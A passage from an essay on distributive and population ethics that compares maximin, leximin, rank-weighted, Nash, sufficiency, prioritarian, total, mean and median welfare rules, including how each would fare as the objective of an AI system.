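Maximin ranks (0, 0, 6.1, 7, 9) and (0, 1, 7, 8, 10) equally, although four people are better off in the second and nobody is worse off. Leximin ranks the second higher.

Neither maximin nor leximin limits how much better-off people must give up to help the worst-off person. Suppose the alternative to E is (4.4, 100, 100, 100, 100). Both rules choose E because its worst-off person has a tenth of a unit more. The encyclopedia describes a pill that could either cure any number of people of a serious chronic condition or keep a slightly worse-off person's headaches from getting slightly more severe. Leximin gives the pill to the person with the headaches.

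A defender of leximin can reply that calling his loss small and their gains large requires comparing gains between people, while leximin is attractive partly because it only requires comparing levels. That reply helps if gains really can't be compared between people, but few of us doubt that curing the disease would do each patient more good than the pill would do for the headaches.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first published in 2014), Hibbard considers maximin as an objective for a powerful AI. In his design, the system learns a model of each person and estimates the value, from 0 to 1, that the person would put on a possible future. It could maximise the average of these values or, following Rawls, the lowest of them. Hibbard rejects maximin partly on political grounds, because even the most progressive societies help people other than the least well off. Maximin also has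 technical problems, since one inconsolably dissatisfied person would keep the minimum low whatever the system did.

Death causes a further difficulty. If the worst-off person is going to die and the system counts the dead as zero, it may have no way to raise the minimum. If it drops the dead from the calculation, it can raise the minimum by letting that person die, or by killing them. Hibbard therefore proposes a concave average,

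(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*uᵢ*),

where *uᵢ* is the value person *i* puts on the future and *f* is a curve that rises and flattens, like *g* above. The dead count as zero, and the system can still improve its score by helping others. He compares the curve to progressive taxation. His proposal is an early example of a prioritarian objective for AI, except that it applies the curve to how people value a future, which may differ from how well their lives go in it. He leaves the choice of *f* open.

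### Weights by rank

A generalised Gini rule ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that depends on their rank, with larger weights for people who are worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers also allow equal weights, so the family of rules ranges from total welfare, which weights everyone equally, to maximin, which gives weight only to the worst-off person.

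When the population is fixed, rank weights have a practical advantage over square roots because we can use them without knowing where zero welfare is. If we add 1 to everyone's welfare in every outcome, all the rank-weighted scores rise by 15 and the order stays the same. With square roots, P then scores 11.78 and E 11.73, so the rule switches from E to P. Ranking outcomes by total welfare doesn't require knowing where zero is either, as long as the population is fixed.

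The disadvantage is that rank-weighted rules violate separability, because whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. The encyclopedia's example has three people, with a weight of 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. Able can rise from 50 to 54 if Baker falls from 100 to 90. Rick, who lives far away, is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off and Baker the best off, so the change adds 12 to the score and subtracts 10. If Rick is at 10, Able is second from the bottom, so the change adds only 8 and still subtracts 10.

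Parfit made a similar point against average welfare: research on how well the ancient Egyptians lived should not affect whether we have children. An AI system with such an objective would also have the practical problem of needing to know about people its decision cannot affect. Temkin accepts that the welfare of unaffected people can matter to a decision. He imagines space travellers who could send a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and he thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if its inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe. Prioritarians can answer that the inhabitants' claim is equally strong either way, and that when others are worse off, we regret that we cannot send the asteroid to them instead.

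Lara Buchak argues for rank weights using Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. Like Harsanyi, she gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, but she argues that the chooser should give extra weight to the worse possibilities. These are the lower ranks, so the chooser follows a generalised Gini rule. Her argument requires rejecting expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's chooser follows.

### Products and baselines

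Nash welfare comes from bargaining theory. It multiplies people's gains over a baseline, usually what each would have without an agreement. The table sets every baseline at zero. If everyone is above zero, maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's welfare. Nash welfare is then a prioritarian rule, because the logarithm rises and flattens as welfare increases.

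Ranking outcomes by the product of people's welfare has the unusual advantage of not requiring a common unit. If we multiply one person's numbers by 100, every outcome's product becomes 100 times larger and the ranking stays the same. This could help a designer who can compare each person's gains with one another but not with anyone else's.

However, the choice depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the fifth person already has 4 and everyone else still starts from zero. P's product is now 1 × 2 × 6 × 7 × 5, or 420, and E's is about 205, so Nash welfare chooses P. The fifth person does better because they already had something. This makes sense for a bargain, which people can walk away from, but would be hard to defend as a way to decide who should get medical care.

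Products also rank outcomes poorly near the baseline. Q and R both score zero, although they are very different. If we take these scores literally, an outcome in which all five people have 0.01 ranks above both, because its product is above zero. d’Aspremont and Gevers avoid this by defining the rule only for outcomes in which everyone gains, which leaves Q and R unranked.

### A threshold of enough

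Sufficiency gives priority to people who fall below a threshold for having enough. The version in the encyclopedia, based on work by Roger Crisp, uses two scores. The first score is the sum of prioritarian values, with everyone above the threshold treated as if they were at it. If two outcomes tie on that score, they are compared by their totals with everyone below the threshold treated as if they were at it. Because the second score only breaks ties, no gain above the threshold can outweigh a loss below it.

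The rule selects R, P or E depending on where we set the threshold. If the threshold is zero, the four outcomes tie on the first score because nobody is below it, and R wins on total welfare. If the threshold is above 0 and no higher than 1, everyone has enough in both P and E, and P wins because its total is higher. If the threshold is above 1 and the first score uses square roots, E wins.

Crisp suggests setting the threshold at the level where an observer would stop feeling compassion. This at least gives a reason for the choice, but there may be no such level. Nils Holtug asks us to imagine that half of the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100, that welfare is proportional to lifespan, and that even 100 years is enough. If a drug could give everyone 200 years instead, many would think that better, although total welfare would be the same and nobody was below the threshold.

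A variant also gives some priority to the worse off among people above the threshold, so it gives the drug to everyone. But it still gives absolute priority to someone just below the threshold over any number of people just above it. In practice, a threshold might be a useful rough rule, for example when a government guarantees a minimum income, even if the importance of welfare doesn't change at that exact point.

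### How steep should the curve be?

Prioritarianism avoids a sharp threshold, but the choice of curve can matter just as much. Replacing the square root (a power of 0.5) with a power of 0.6 gives P 12.40 and E 12.33, so P wins. A power of 0.8 gives R 19.1 and P 17.5, so R wins. All of these curves give priority to the worse off. Parfit accepted that his view does not determine how much priority they should have, and said that we have to use our judgement.

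*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2023) shows that judgements about small trade-offs can have surprising consequences for large ones. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same level of welfare and, whatever that level is, a prioritarian would not let Ann lose half a unit so that Bob could gain one. The unit just above their level must then count for less than the half unit just below it. Because prioritarians give a unit less weight the better off its recipient is, that half unit counts for at most half as much as the whole unit below their level. Each unit therefore counts for less than half as much as the one before it.

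A prioritarian who counts each extra unit of a person's welfare half as much as the one before must refuse to let Ann fall from 100 to 99 so that Bob can rise from 100 to a million. If Ann's lost unit counts as 1, Bob's gains count as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, and that total stays below 1 however much he gains.

The square-root rule avoids this because it does not share the starting judgement. At level 100, it allows Ann to lose half a unit so that Bob can gain one. A prioritarian can therefore avoid the problem by caring less about small inequalities, at least among people who are well off. Nebel and Stefánsson find even stronger versions of the problem for a widely held family of egalitarian views. I think the result is a good reason to test a proposed curve on large stakes before giving it to an AI system, and a weaker reason to give up prioritarianism altogether.

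Prioritarians also differ in what they apply the curve to. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, points out that some apply it to an intuitive quantity of welfare and others to the utilities that represent choices between gambles. She treats these as entirely distinct theories, open to different objections. The difference matters to a designer who infers utilities from people's choices between gambles. If people are risk-averse about their own welfare, these utilities already flatten as welfare rises, and applying a prioritarian curve flattens them again.

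### Gambles that everyone wants

Suppose the choice is between a certain welfare of 4 for each person in a group and a single coin toss that leaves everyone at 9 or everyone at 0. Everyone prefers the toss, which has an expected welfare of 4.5. The square-root rule gives each person's certain 4 a value of 2. If we apply the rule to the final outcomes and then average, the toss has a value of 1.5 per person, half of √9. The rule therefore ranks the toss below the certain 4, even though everyone prefers the toss and neither outcome creates any inequality.

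This way of handling risk is called ex post prioritarianism. Hibbard's AI would use it, because his equations apply the curve within each possible future and then average across futures. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that it gives the wrong answer even when only one person is involved. In their example, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would leave her at a welfare level of 4 or 7, and the other at 2 or 10. The second has the higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5, but ex post prioritarianism with a square-root curve favours the first. Some prioritarians accept this, because a benefit to Anandi is more urgent if she turns out to be badly off. Others would use the curve only to settle conflicts between people.

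Ex ante prioritarianism applies the curve to each person's expected welfare instead. The shared toss is then worth √4.5, or about 2.12 per person, which beats the √4 = 2 from a certain 4. Now suppose heads gives Ann 9 and Bob 0, and tails does the reverse. Both still expect 4.5, so the ex ante rule still chooses the toss. But however the coin lands, one person will have 9 and the other 0, for a total square-root score of 3. Giving both people 4 would score 4, so the decision-maker knows before the toss that it will rank the result below the alternative.

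People sometimes accept equal chances in place of equal results. Manski cites jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery. Income tax law, by contrast, requires people with the same income, deductions and exemptions to pay the same tax. These examples show that equal chances can matter, but not that they should always take precedence over how people end up.

A third method averages the equally distributed equivalents of the possible outcomes. The shared toss gets 4.5, which is more than 4, while Ann and Bob's toss gets 2.25, which is less than 4. This separates the gamble that creates inequality from the one that doesn't. But the method still rules out a gamble that Ann and Bob both want, and it can make a decision depend on people the decision doesn't affect.

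Other distribution-sensitive rules have the same problem with Ann and Bob's toss. Maximin scores the toss 0 and the alternative 4, while rank weights of 2 and 1 score them 9 and 12. As the encyclopedia explains, any rule that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle must sometimes either reject a gamble that is better for everyone or choose one whose result it will rank below the alternative whatever happens. Total welfare avoids this conflict only because it is indifferent to how a fixed total is distributed.

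All of this assumes Bernoulli's hypothesis, that higher expected welfare always makes a gamble better for a person. If people should instead be cautious about their own welfare, Harsanyi's other premises lead to prioritarianism. *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Adler and Holtug, 2025) points out that the same curve then describes both the caution and the priority. With square roots, the toss between 0 and 9 is worse for each person than a guaranteed 4, so they would be mistaken to want it. This removes the conflict only if the right amount of caution for one person matches the right amount of priority between people. If people should be less cautious than that, ex post prioritarianism will still sometimes reject gambles that are better for all of them.

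## Total and mean welfare when the number of people can change

Adding a sixth person with low but positive welfare to P raised the total and lowered the mean. Total and mean welfare can disagree much more sharply when the numbers are larger. Suppose a planner can bring about either 1,000 people with a lifetime welfare of 90 each or 100,000 people with a lifetime welfare of 1 each. The second population has the higher total, 100,000 compared with 90,000, so a planner maximising total welfare would choose it, while one maximising mean welfare would choose the first.

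### The Repugnant Conclusion

A life at welfare level 1 is barely worth living, but enough such lives will have a higher total than the first population, however large and happy it is. Maximising total welfare therefore leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Henry Sidgwick had already noticed this implication in 1874, according to *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision*.

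Giving priority to the worse off makes the conclusion easier to reach. If we add up the square roots of people's welfare instead of welfare itself, 1,000 people at 90 score about 9,487, so 9,500 people at 1 are enough to outrank them. With the plain total, it would take more than 90,000 people at 1.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that we should accept the conclusion. Its main argument uses an intermediate population, adapted here to the numbers above.

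| Population | Welfare | Total | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 people at 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 91, plus 99,000 others at 0.05 | 95,950 | 0.96 |
| Z | The same 100,000 people as in A+, all at 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they are all equally well off. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

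Anyone who wants to rank A highest has to reject one of these steps. Few people will reject the second, since that would mean thinking equality makes things worse. Someone who gives up transitivity, and prefers A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z, would pay a little for each swap and end up back at A with less money. They would then be willing to make the same swaps again.

Most opponents reject the first step, as anyone who ranks populations by mean welfare must. Huemer replies that A+ is better even if the extra people's welfare doesn't count, because the original 1,000 are better off. If it does count, the extra people also have something to be glad of.

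Torbjörn Tännsjö used a similar argument in 2002, with many small steps instead of two. At each step the existing people gain, an equal number of less happy people join them, and the planner then makes everyone equally happy.

### Can we trust the intuition?

Huemer also suggests why the conclusion might seem repugnant even if it is true. People may be imagining which population they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They are bad at picturing large numbers, and worse at seeing how small quantities build up. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after being folded in half fifty times. They may also picture a life at welfare level 1 as miserable.

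Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses examples to try to weaken the intuition that a smaller, happier population is better. In one example, ten billion people live very well, but they use up the Earth's resources and are the last generation. In the alternative, people live modestly for millions of years. It is much less obvious here that the first outcome is better. In another example, the happy population consists of ten billion contented blue whales, and the larger one consists of ordinary people with their usual anxieties and griefs.

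Parfit (2016) denied that most people resist the conclusion because they fail to imagine large numbers. The example of 1,000 people against 100,000 supports him to some extent. Those are the populations of a school and a small city, so anyone who objects to choosing the second can't just be failing to imagine billions. Parfit thought the losses would include the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, and that no amount of muzak and potatoes could make up for them. Huemer answers that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, and others only slightly worse than Haydn, so it is hard to see where there could be a gap in quality that no quantity could make up for.

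These explanations give us a reason to trust the intuition less. Tännsjö admits that they don't give us an intuition that Z is better, so the case for Z still depends on arguments like the one from A to A+ to Z.

### Similar conclusions for other views

Rejecting total welfare because of the Repugnant Conclusion only makes sense if the alternatives avoid it. Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that they don't, once the comparison includes people who exist whichever option is chosen. The usual definition compares two whole populations and leaves these people out, but real choices always involve them, even if they are only people who have already died.

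In one of their cases, ten people each have a welfare of −10 that cannot be improved. A planner can add either ten people with a welfare of 9 each or 10,000 people with a welfare of one millionth of a unit each. The first option gives a total of −10 and a mean of −0.5. The second gives a total of about −100 and a mean of about −0.01. A planner who maximises the mean therefore creates the 10,000 barely worthwhile lives, while one who maximises the total creates the ten good ones.

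A defender of the mean could say this case is different because the new people make the average life less bad. But adding them does nothing for the ten who are already suffering, so it is hard to see why that should matter.

Spears and Budolfson prove that a broad class of rules has implications of this kind, and conclude that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be a test for a theory of population. To include rules such as maximin, they must widen the definition to cover tiny gains for people who already exist. It is more debatable whether those cases are equally repugnant, but the argument against using the Repugnant Conclusion to favour the mean over the total doesn't depend on them.

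### Raising the mean by removing people

The mean of a group rises whenever someone below it leaves. Here is what happens if a planner starts with P and keeps removing people who are below the mean, beginning with the worst off:

| People remaining | Total | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 25 | 5 |
| 2, 6, 7, 9 | 24 | 6 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 22 | 7.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

The people at 6 and 7 started above the mean, but they are below it once the two worst-off people are removed. Removing the people at 6 and 7 then raises the mean again. Removals can keep raising the mean until everyone left is equally well off.

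Many philosophers have used this as an objection to the mean. *Problems of Population Theory* (McMahan, 1981) points out that the objection assumes we average only over the survivors, and reports Parfit's suggestion that we should average over everyone who ever lives. Suppose the person at 2 has had one unit of welfare so far and would get the other later. If a planner kills this person and counts only survivors, the mean rises from 5 to 5.75. If the planner counts everyone who ever lives, the victim is still included, with a welfare of 1, and the mean falls to 4.8.

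On the lifetime version, killing someone whose remaining life would be good therefore lowers the mean, other things being equal. But if the person at 2 is never conceived, they are not counted, and the mean is 5.75. A system that controlled births and maximised this mean would have a reason to prevent the birth of any child whose lifetime welfare it expected to be below the mean, unless the child would benefit others enough to make up the difference.

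A designer could easily end up with a mean-welfare objective that rewards killing. If a system's yearly score is the mean welfare of the people alive at the time, the score leaves out the dead, so killing someone whose welfare is below the mean can raise it. This is true even if the system measures each survivor's welfare over a whole life.

Averaging welfare over the years of a life would also count some good extra years as a loss. Suppose someone has had 40 years at 10 units of welfare a year and can expect another 20 at 8. Living those 20 years would raise their lifetime total from 400 to 560 but lower their yearly mean from 10 to 9.33. McMahan's defence of the mean therefore assumes that we add up welfare within each life and take the mean only across people.

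### The Sadistic Conclusion

Maximising the mean can also favour creating a person whose life is worse than no life at all over creating people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose there are 100 people at 10, and the planner must add either one person at −10 or fifty people at 5. Adding the one person gives a total of 990 and a mean of 9.80. Adding the fifty gives a total of 1,250 and a mean of 8.33. A planner that maximises the mean therefore adds the person at −10.

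Adding nobody would be even better by the mean. A defender of the mean can say that both additions are losses and the planner is choosing the smaller one. But it is strange to call the fifty lives a loss when they are good for the people living them and harm nobody else.

Judged by mean welfare, adding an excellent life can make the world worse. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give the example of a professor in a rich country today. If the future is long and wonderful enough, the professor's welfare is below the mean of everyone who ever lives, so adding another life like that lowers the mean.

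A possible compromise is to multiply the mean by a factor that grows with the population but levels off, which philosophers call a variable-value view. If the factor is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), where *n* is the number of people, 1,000 people at 90 score 45, while any number of people at 1 score less than 1, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding someone at 5 raises the score of a population of ten people at 10 but lowers the score of a million people at 10. With large populations, the view behaves like the mean and also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

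Spears and Stefánsson find another problem with such views. Their argument assumes that humanity's future will be long and better than its past, and that adding a person who is very well off by today's standards should not make the world worse. To satisfy the second assumption, the factor has to level off so slowly that huge numbers of barely worthwhile lives outrank many populations of very happy people. There is still a limit to what such lives can outweigh, but it is probably too high for people who find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable.

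### Ancient Egypt and distant strangers

McMahan objects that the lifetime mean makes whether a person should have a child now depend partly on how well people lived in the Stone Age. Parfit's later version, about the ancient Egyptians, is now known as the Egyptology objection. A child with an expected welfare of 5 would raise the mean if everyone else averages 4 and lower it if everyone else averages 6, even if that difference is due entirely to people who died thousands of years ago.

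Ignoring people we know little about does not solve the problem, because new records alone can then reverse the ranking. In McMahan's example, we can add either 100,000 people at welfare level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50. If we average over these and 10,000 existing people at level 1, adding the smaller group is better, with a mean of 5.45 against 4.64. If historians then discover that a million people in the recent past were also at level 1, and we include them, adding the larger group is better, with a mean of 1.36 against 1.05.

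*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) describes Kalle Grill's sum-of-averages view, which keeps averaging but doesn't make today's choices depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. It takes the mean lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and adds up these means. On this view, a long happy future is much better than an empty one, but doubling the number of people born each year makes no difference if the means stay the same. Climate economists often use similar formulas, partly for convenience.

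Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at the same time doesn't make two people relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians, whom she could never meet or hear of. If animals count, parents might have a reason to avoid having a child in a year when cicadas hatch, because a happy child raises the mean more in a smaller group.

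They also show that the view can favour a change that is worse for everyone. The same three people exist in both outcomes below, but in the second, one of them is born later and all three have one unit less.

| Outcome | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of the two means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 21 and 31 (mean 26) | 11 (mean 11) | 37 |
| Second | 30 (mean 30) | 20 and 10 (mean 15) | 45 |

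The person whose welfare falls from 21 to 20 lowered the first period's mean and now raises the second period's mean. This is a serious defect in a proposed improvement, because neither the total nor the overall mean can rise when the same people exist and all are worse off.

### A large background population

McMahan's example becomes easier to understand if we look at how far a new group moves the mean. Suppose *N* people with mean welfare *m* exist whatever we do. Adding *n* people with welfare *w*₁ to *wₙ* changes the mean by

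[(*w*₁ − *m*) + (*w*₂ − *m*) + … + (*wₙ* − *m*)] / (*N* + *n*).

If *N* is much larger than any group we could add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the best group is the one with the largest sum of welfare above *m*. In McMahan's case, this sum is 100,000 × 4 = 400,000 for the larger group and 1,000 × 49 = 49,000 for the smaller. Adding the smaller group gives the higher mean only when the background population is small enough that the larger group's extra people greatly increase the denominator.

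Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of this result and argue that it matters in practice. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option has the higher mean however many people we create, because the second keeps the mean below 1.5. But if there is also a vast unaffected population at 1, the second option has the higher mean once we create slightly more than 20 billion people.

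So maximising the mean may give a planner a strong reason to care about the size of the future population. Tarsney and Thomas argue that past humans and animals make the background population substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. If most of those animals had lives barely worth living, *m* is close to zero, and maximising the mean comes close to maximising the total. If their lives were bad, *m* is negative, and adding bad lives counts as an improvement when their welfare is above *m*. The result therefore depends heavily on whether animals count and how well their lives go, which we know little about.

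### Critical levels

A critical-level view has a similar threshold, but we choose it instead of taking it from the background population. The view subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare and adds up the results, so adding a person is an improvement only if their welfare is above that level. This doesn't depend on anyone else's welfare, so the Egyptology objection doesn't apply.

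With a critical level of 5, the 1,000 people at 90 score 85,000 and the 100,000 people at 1 score −400,000. But 100,000 people at 6 score 100,000, so a large population just above the critical level can still score higher than a small one with excellent lives. This may be acceptable if a life at 6 is fairly good, which is a reason to set the critical level high.

Greaves explains that setting the critical level high also causes problems, because adding a life between zero and that level makes the world worse even though the life is worth living. With a level of 5, adding fifty people at 4 lowers the score by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 15. Huemer points out the even worse implication that 24,000 people with lives at 1, who score −96,000, are a worse population than 1,000 people in torment at −90, who score −95,000. Raising the critical level makes both problems worse.

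### Neutrality about new people

Many people would object that all these calculations count the creation of a happy person as a gain or a loss. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Views based on this idea are called person-affecting. Most of their supporters still think it is bad to create a person whose life would be miserable.

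Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, shares the intuition but finds it hard to turn into a consistent ranking. For example, a couple might be able to have a child with welfare 1, have the same child with welfare 2, or have no child, with no effect on anyone else. If "neutral" means that having a child is exactly as good as not having one, then the first two options are each as good as the third and so as good as each other, even though the child is plainly better off in the second.

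We could avoid this by saying that the comparison depends on the available options: having the child at 1 is fine if the alternative is no child, but not if the child could have been at 2. Broome's next example is harder. It has two parents, a first child and a possible second child, listed in that order, with a dash for someone who doesn't exist:

- *a*: 4, 4, 6, 1
- *b*: 4, 4, 5, –
- *c*: 4, 4, 4, 4

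If only people who exist in both options count, *a* is better than *b* because the first child gains, and *b* is better than *c* for the same reason. But everyone exists in both *c* and *a*, and *c* is better than *a* because it has more total welfare, equally shared. Each option is therefore worse than one of the others.

Some person-affecting views count only people who will exist whatever we decide. These views break the circle by ignoring the second child when all three options are available, but they also ignore a large difference in how well that child's life could go. The problem is worse for social policy. McMahan explains that any major policy changes when people conceive, and therefore who exists, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without the policy. A policy that ruins life in the distant future could then be bad for none of the people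 these views count.

Other views minimise harm, measured as how far each person falls short of the best life they could have had. Greaves objects that these views can favour having no child over having a very happy one, because the child could have been happier still. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* (Pettersson 2013) argues more generally that, at least for social policy, neutrality is hard to interpret without creating reasons to prefer an empty future. If bad lives count against creating people and good lives never count in favour, there is a reason to prefer an empty future to any future with some bad lives.

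All of these views have costs, and impossibility proofs show that no theory of population can satisfy every requirement that seems reasonable.

### What the public prefers

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of experiments, with 4,374 participants in all, on how lay people judge populations of different sizes and compositions. On average, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than neutral. They also gave suffering more weight than happiness, so it took a larger number of happy people to outweigh a given number of unhappy ones.

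Participants in studies by Caviola and colleagues cared about both total and mean welfare. They even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the mean. For example, adding 100 people at −5 to 100 people at −10 raises the mean from −10 to −7.5, although it only adds suffering. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total. This suggests that some support for the mean comes from quick judgements, though a prompt to reflect could also push people towards whichever answer is easier to justify with arithmetic.

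*Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) asked 115 UK adults to divide a budget between two groups in 22 scenarios. Participants used sliders to set each group's health-related quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100, and saw the resulting total, mean and minimum. The first ten scenarios had fixed populations. In the other twelve, one group did not yet exist, and participants decided whether to create it, which would use some of the budget. The paper uses these choices to estimate a social welfare function for each participant.

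By these estimates, 63.3% of participants maximised total welfare and 21.5% maximised the mean, leaving about 15% in between. Just over half (54.4%) had a critical level above zero, including 94.1% of those who maximised the mean but only 38.0% of those who maximised the total. The largest group (39.2%) maximised the total with a critical level of zero. Nearly everyone (98.7%) was also willing to give up some overall health to reduce inequality, so most of those who favoured the total did not favour a plain sum. These percentages are all consistent with a group of 79 people, but several are impossible with the full sample of 115, so they probably leave out about a third of participants.

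The scale makes the critical levels hard to interpret. Zero stood for the worst health that participants could imagine, which many would consider worse than not existing. Someone who refused to create people at 10 out of 100 may have thought that those lives would not be worth living, which is compatible with maximising total welfare. Or they may have held a critical-level view in the philosophers' sense, which also rejects some lives that are worth living. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

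## Median welfare

The median ranks P (1, 2, 6, 7, 9) above R (0, 0, 0, 0, 40), while the total and the mean rank R higher. The median is 6 in P and 0 in R, and would stay at 0 in R however much the best-off person gained.

In *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff illustrates the appeal of the median with family size. People used to say that the average family had 2.4 children, although no family does. We could instead find a real family in the middle and count its children. Similarly, someone might think the goal is to make the average person as happy as possible, which is different from maximising average happiness. In a population of 99, this person is no less happy than 49 others and no happier than the other 49. Different people can occupy the middle position in different outcomes.

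### Wolff's five tests

Wolff lists five problems for mean welfare and asks whether the median avoids them. One is that the mean ranks outcomes the same way as the total when the population is fixed. The median avoids this problem. Raising the best-off person in P from 9 to 900 increases the total but leaves the median at 6. Redistributing P's 25 units as 1, 2, 7, 7 and 8 raises the median to 7 but leaves the total unchanged.

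The median is also easier to measure, because it requires comparing levels of welfare but not gains. Wolff thinks this could still be difficult, but far less daunting.

Utility monsters, which are imaginary beings that turn resources into welfare much more efficiently than anyone else, are also less of a problem. Giving everything to one of them will probably lower the median. Even if the middle person in P is a utility monster, raising their welfare from 6 to 40 raises the median only to 7, because the person at 7 is then in the middle. The planner would have a reason to keep giving resources to utility monsters only if they made up about half the population.

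Like the mean, however, the median can rise when people are removed. Removing the worst-off person from P raises its median to 6.5, halfway between the people at 6 and 7. Removing the next worst-off person raises it to 7, and the planner can keep raising it this way until only the person at 9 is left. If the planner used the lower of the two middle values instead of their average, the first removal would not change the median, but the second would still raise it to 7.

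Counting everyone who ever lives does more to discourage killing under the mean than under the median. In the earlier example, killing the person at 2 before they get their second unit of welfare changes P to (1, 1, 6, 7, 9). This lowers the mean but leaves the median at 6. A planner that maximises the median is therefore indifferent to the killing, and even a tiny benefit to the middle person would justify it under that objective.

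Wolff's remaining test is victimisation, meaning the sacrifice of some people for the benefit of others, and he thinks the median does much worse on it than the mean. A planner who maximises the mean prefers P, but one who maximises the median prefers Q (0, 0, 6.1, 7, 9), taking everything from the two worst-off people to give the middle person an extra 0.1 units.

Wolff suggests that at least a majority must benefit from such a sacrifice, since raising the median requires raising everyone above it. But only one person gains from P to Q, because the people at 7 and 9 were already above 6.1. By the median, even (0, 0, 6.1, 6.1, 6.1) is better than P, although four people lose and one gains only 0.1.

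If a planner could divide welfare freely, maximising the median would benefit a majority. With 25 units to divide among five people, the planner would give three people about 8.33 each and the other two nothing. Among 101 people, 50 would get nothing. Wolff similarly expects a huge gap between the middle person and the next person down.

Wolff concludes that median utilitarianism "deserves its neglect". Because it counts only the middle position, it resists utility monsters but also victimises the worse off. Wolff also considers the mode, the most common level of welfare, which requires sorting people into bands because two people's welfare may never be exactly equal. A planner could raise the mode by removing everyone outside the happiest band.

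### Adding people

Ranking populations by median welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its usual form, because 1,000 people at welfare 90 have a higher median than any number of people at welfare 1.

But adding people can lower the median sharply without harming anyone. If ten people at 0.5 join the five in P, the median falls from 6 to 0.5, because the eighth of the fifteen people is at 0.5. The original five are as well off as before, the new people have lives slightly worth living, and the total rises from 25 to 30. The mean also falls, from 5 to 2, but it still partly reflects how well off the original five are.

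Adding one person at −10 to P instead would lower the median to 4. A median-maximising planner who had to choose between these additions would therefore create the miserable person, which is a case of the Sadistic Conclusion. The planner would also be indifferent to adding a person at −100 together with one at 6.5, because the person at 6 would still be in the middle.

In a very large population, one new person moves the median by about the same tiny amount whether their life is slightly better than the median or wonderful. The planner would in effect add one for each new person above the median and subtract one for each new person below it. Creating 1,001 people slightly above the median would then be better than creating 1,000 people with wonderful lives. The mean, unlike the median, depends on how far above it each new life is.

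### What it costs to compare only levels

The median needs less information than the total, but this has a price. Under the conditions of Blackorby and Bossert's theorem, described earlier, a rule that compares only levels must follow one fixed position in the order from worst off to best off. The economists Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts published versions of this result in 1979 and 1980, and Roberts (2006) sets it out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. His version also covers rules that ignore people's names and prefer any outcome in which everyone is better off, but it allows abrupt changes in the ranking. Its other conditions, for a fixed population, are:

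- The rule ranks all the outcomes, whatever people's welfare in them might be.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two.
- The ranking stays the same if we replace the welfare numbers with any others that preserve their order. This condition expresses the idea that only levels are comparable.

Such a rule must rank one outcome above another whenever the person in its chosen position is better off in the first. It can use other positions to break ties, so this class of rules includes leximin.

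For five people, there are five positions to choose from:

| Position the rule follows | P | Q | R | E | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst off (maximin) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | E |
| Second from the bottom | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | E |
| Middle (median) | 6 | 6.1 | 0 | 4.5 | Q |
| Second from the top | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.5 | P and Q tie |
| Best off (maximax) | 9 | 9 | 40 | 4.5 | R |

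The median, maximin and maximax are therefore closely related, although they choose three different outcomes here.

We can see why the theorem holds with two people. The worse-off position has more welfare in (4, 6) than in (3, 8), but the better-off position has less. If a rule prefers (4, 6), it must also prefer (3.01, 6) to (3, 1,000), because replacing 3, 4, 6 and 8 with 3, 3.01, 6 and 1,000 preserves their order. The rule must therefore favour the worse-off position however little that position gains and however much the other loses.

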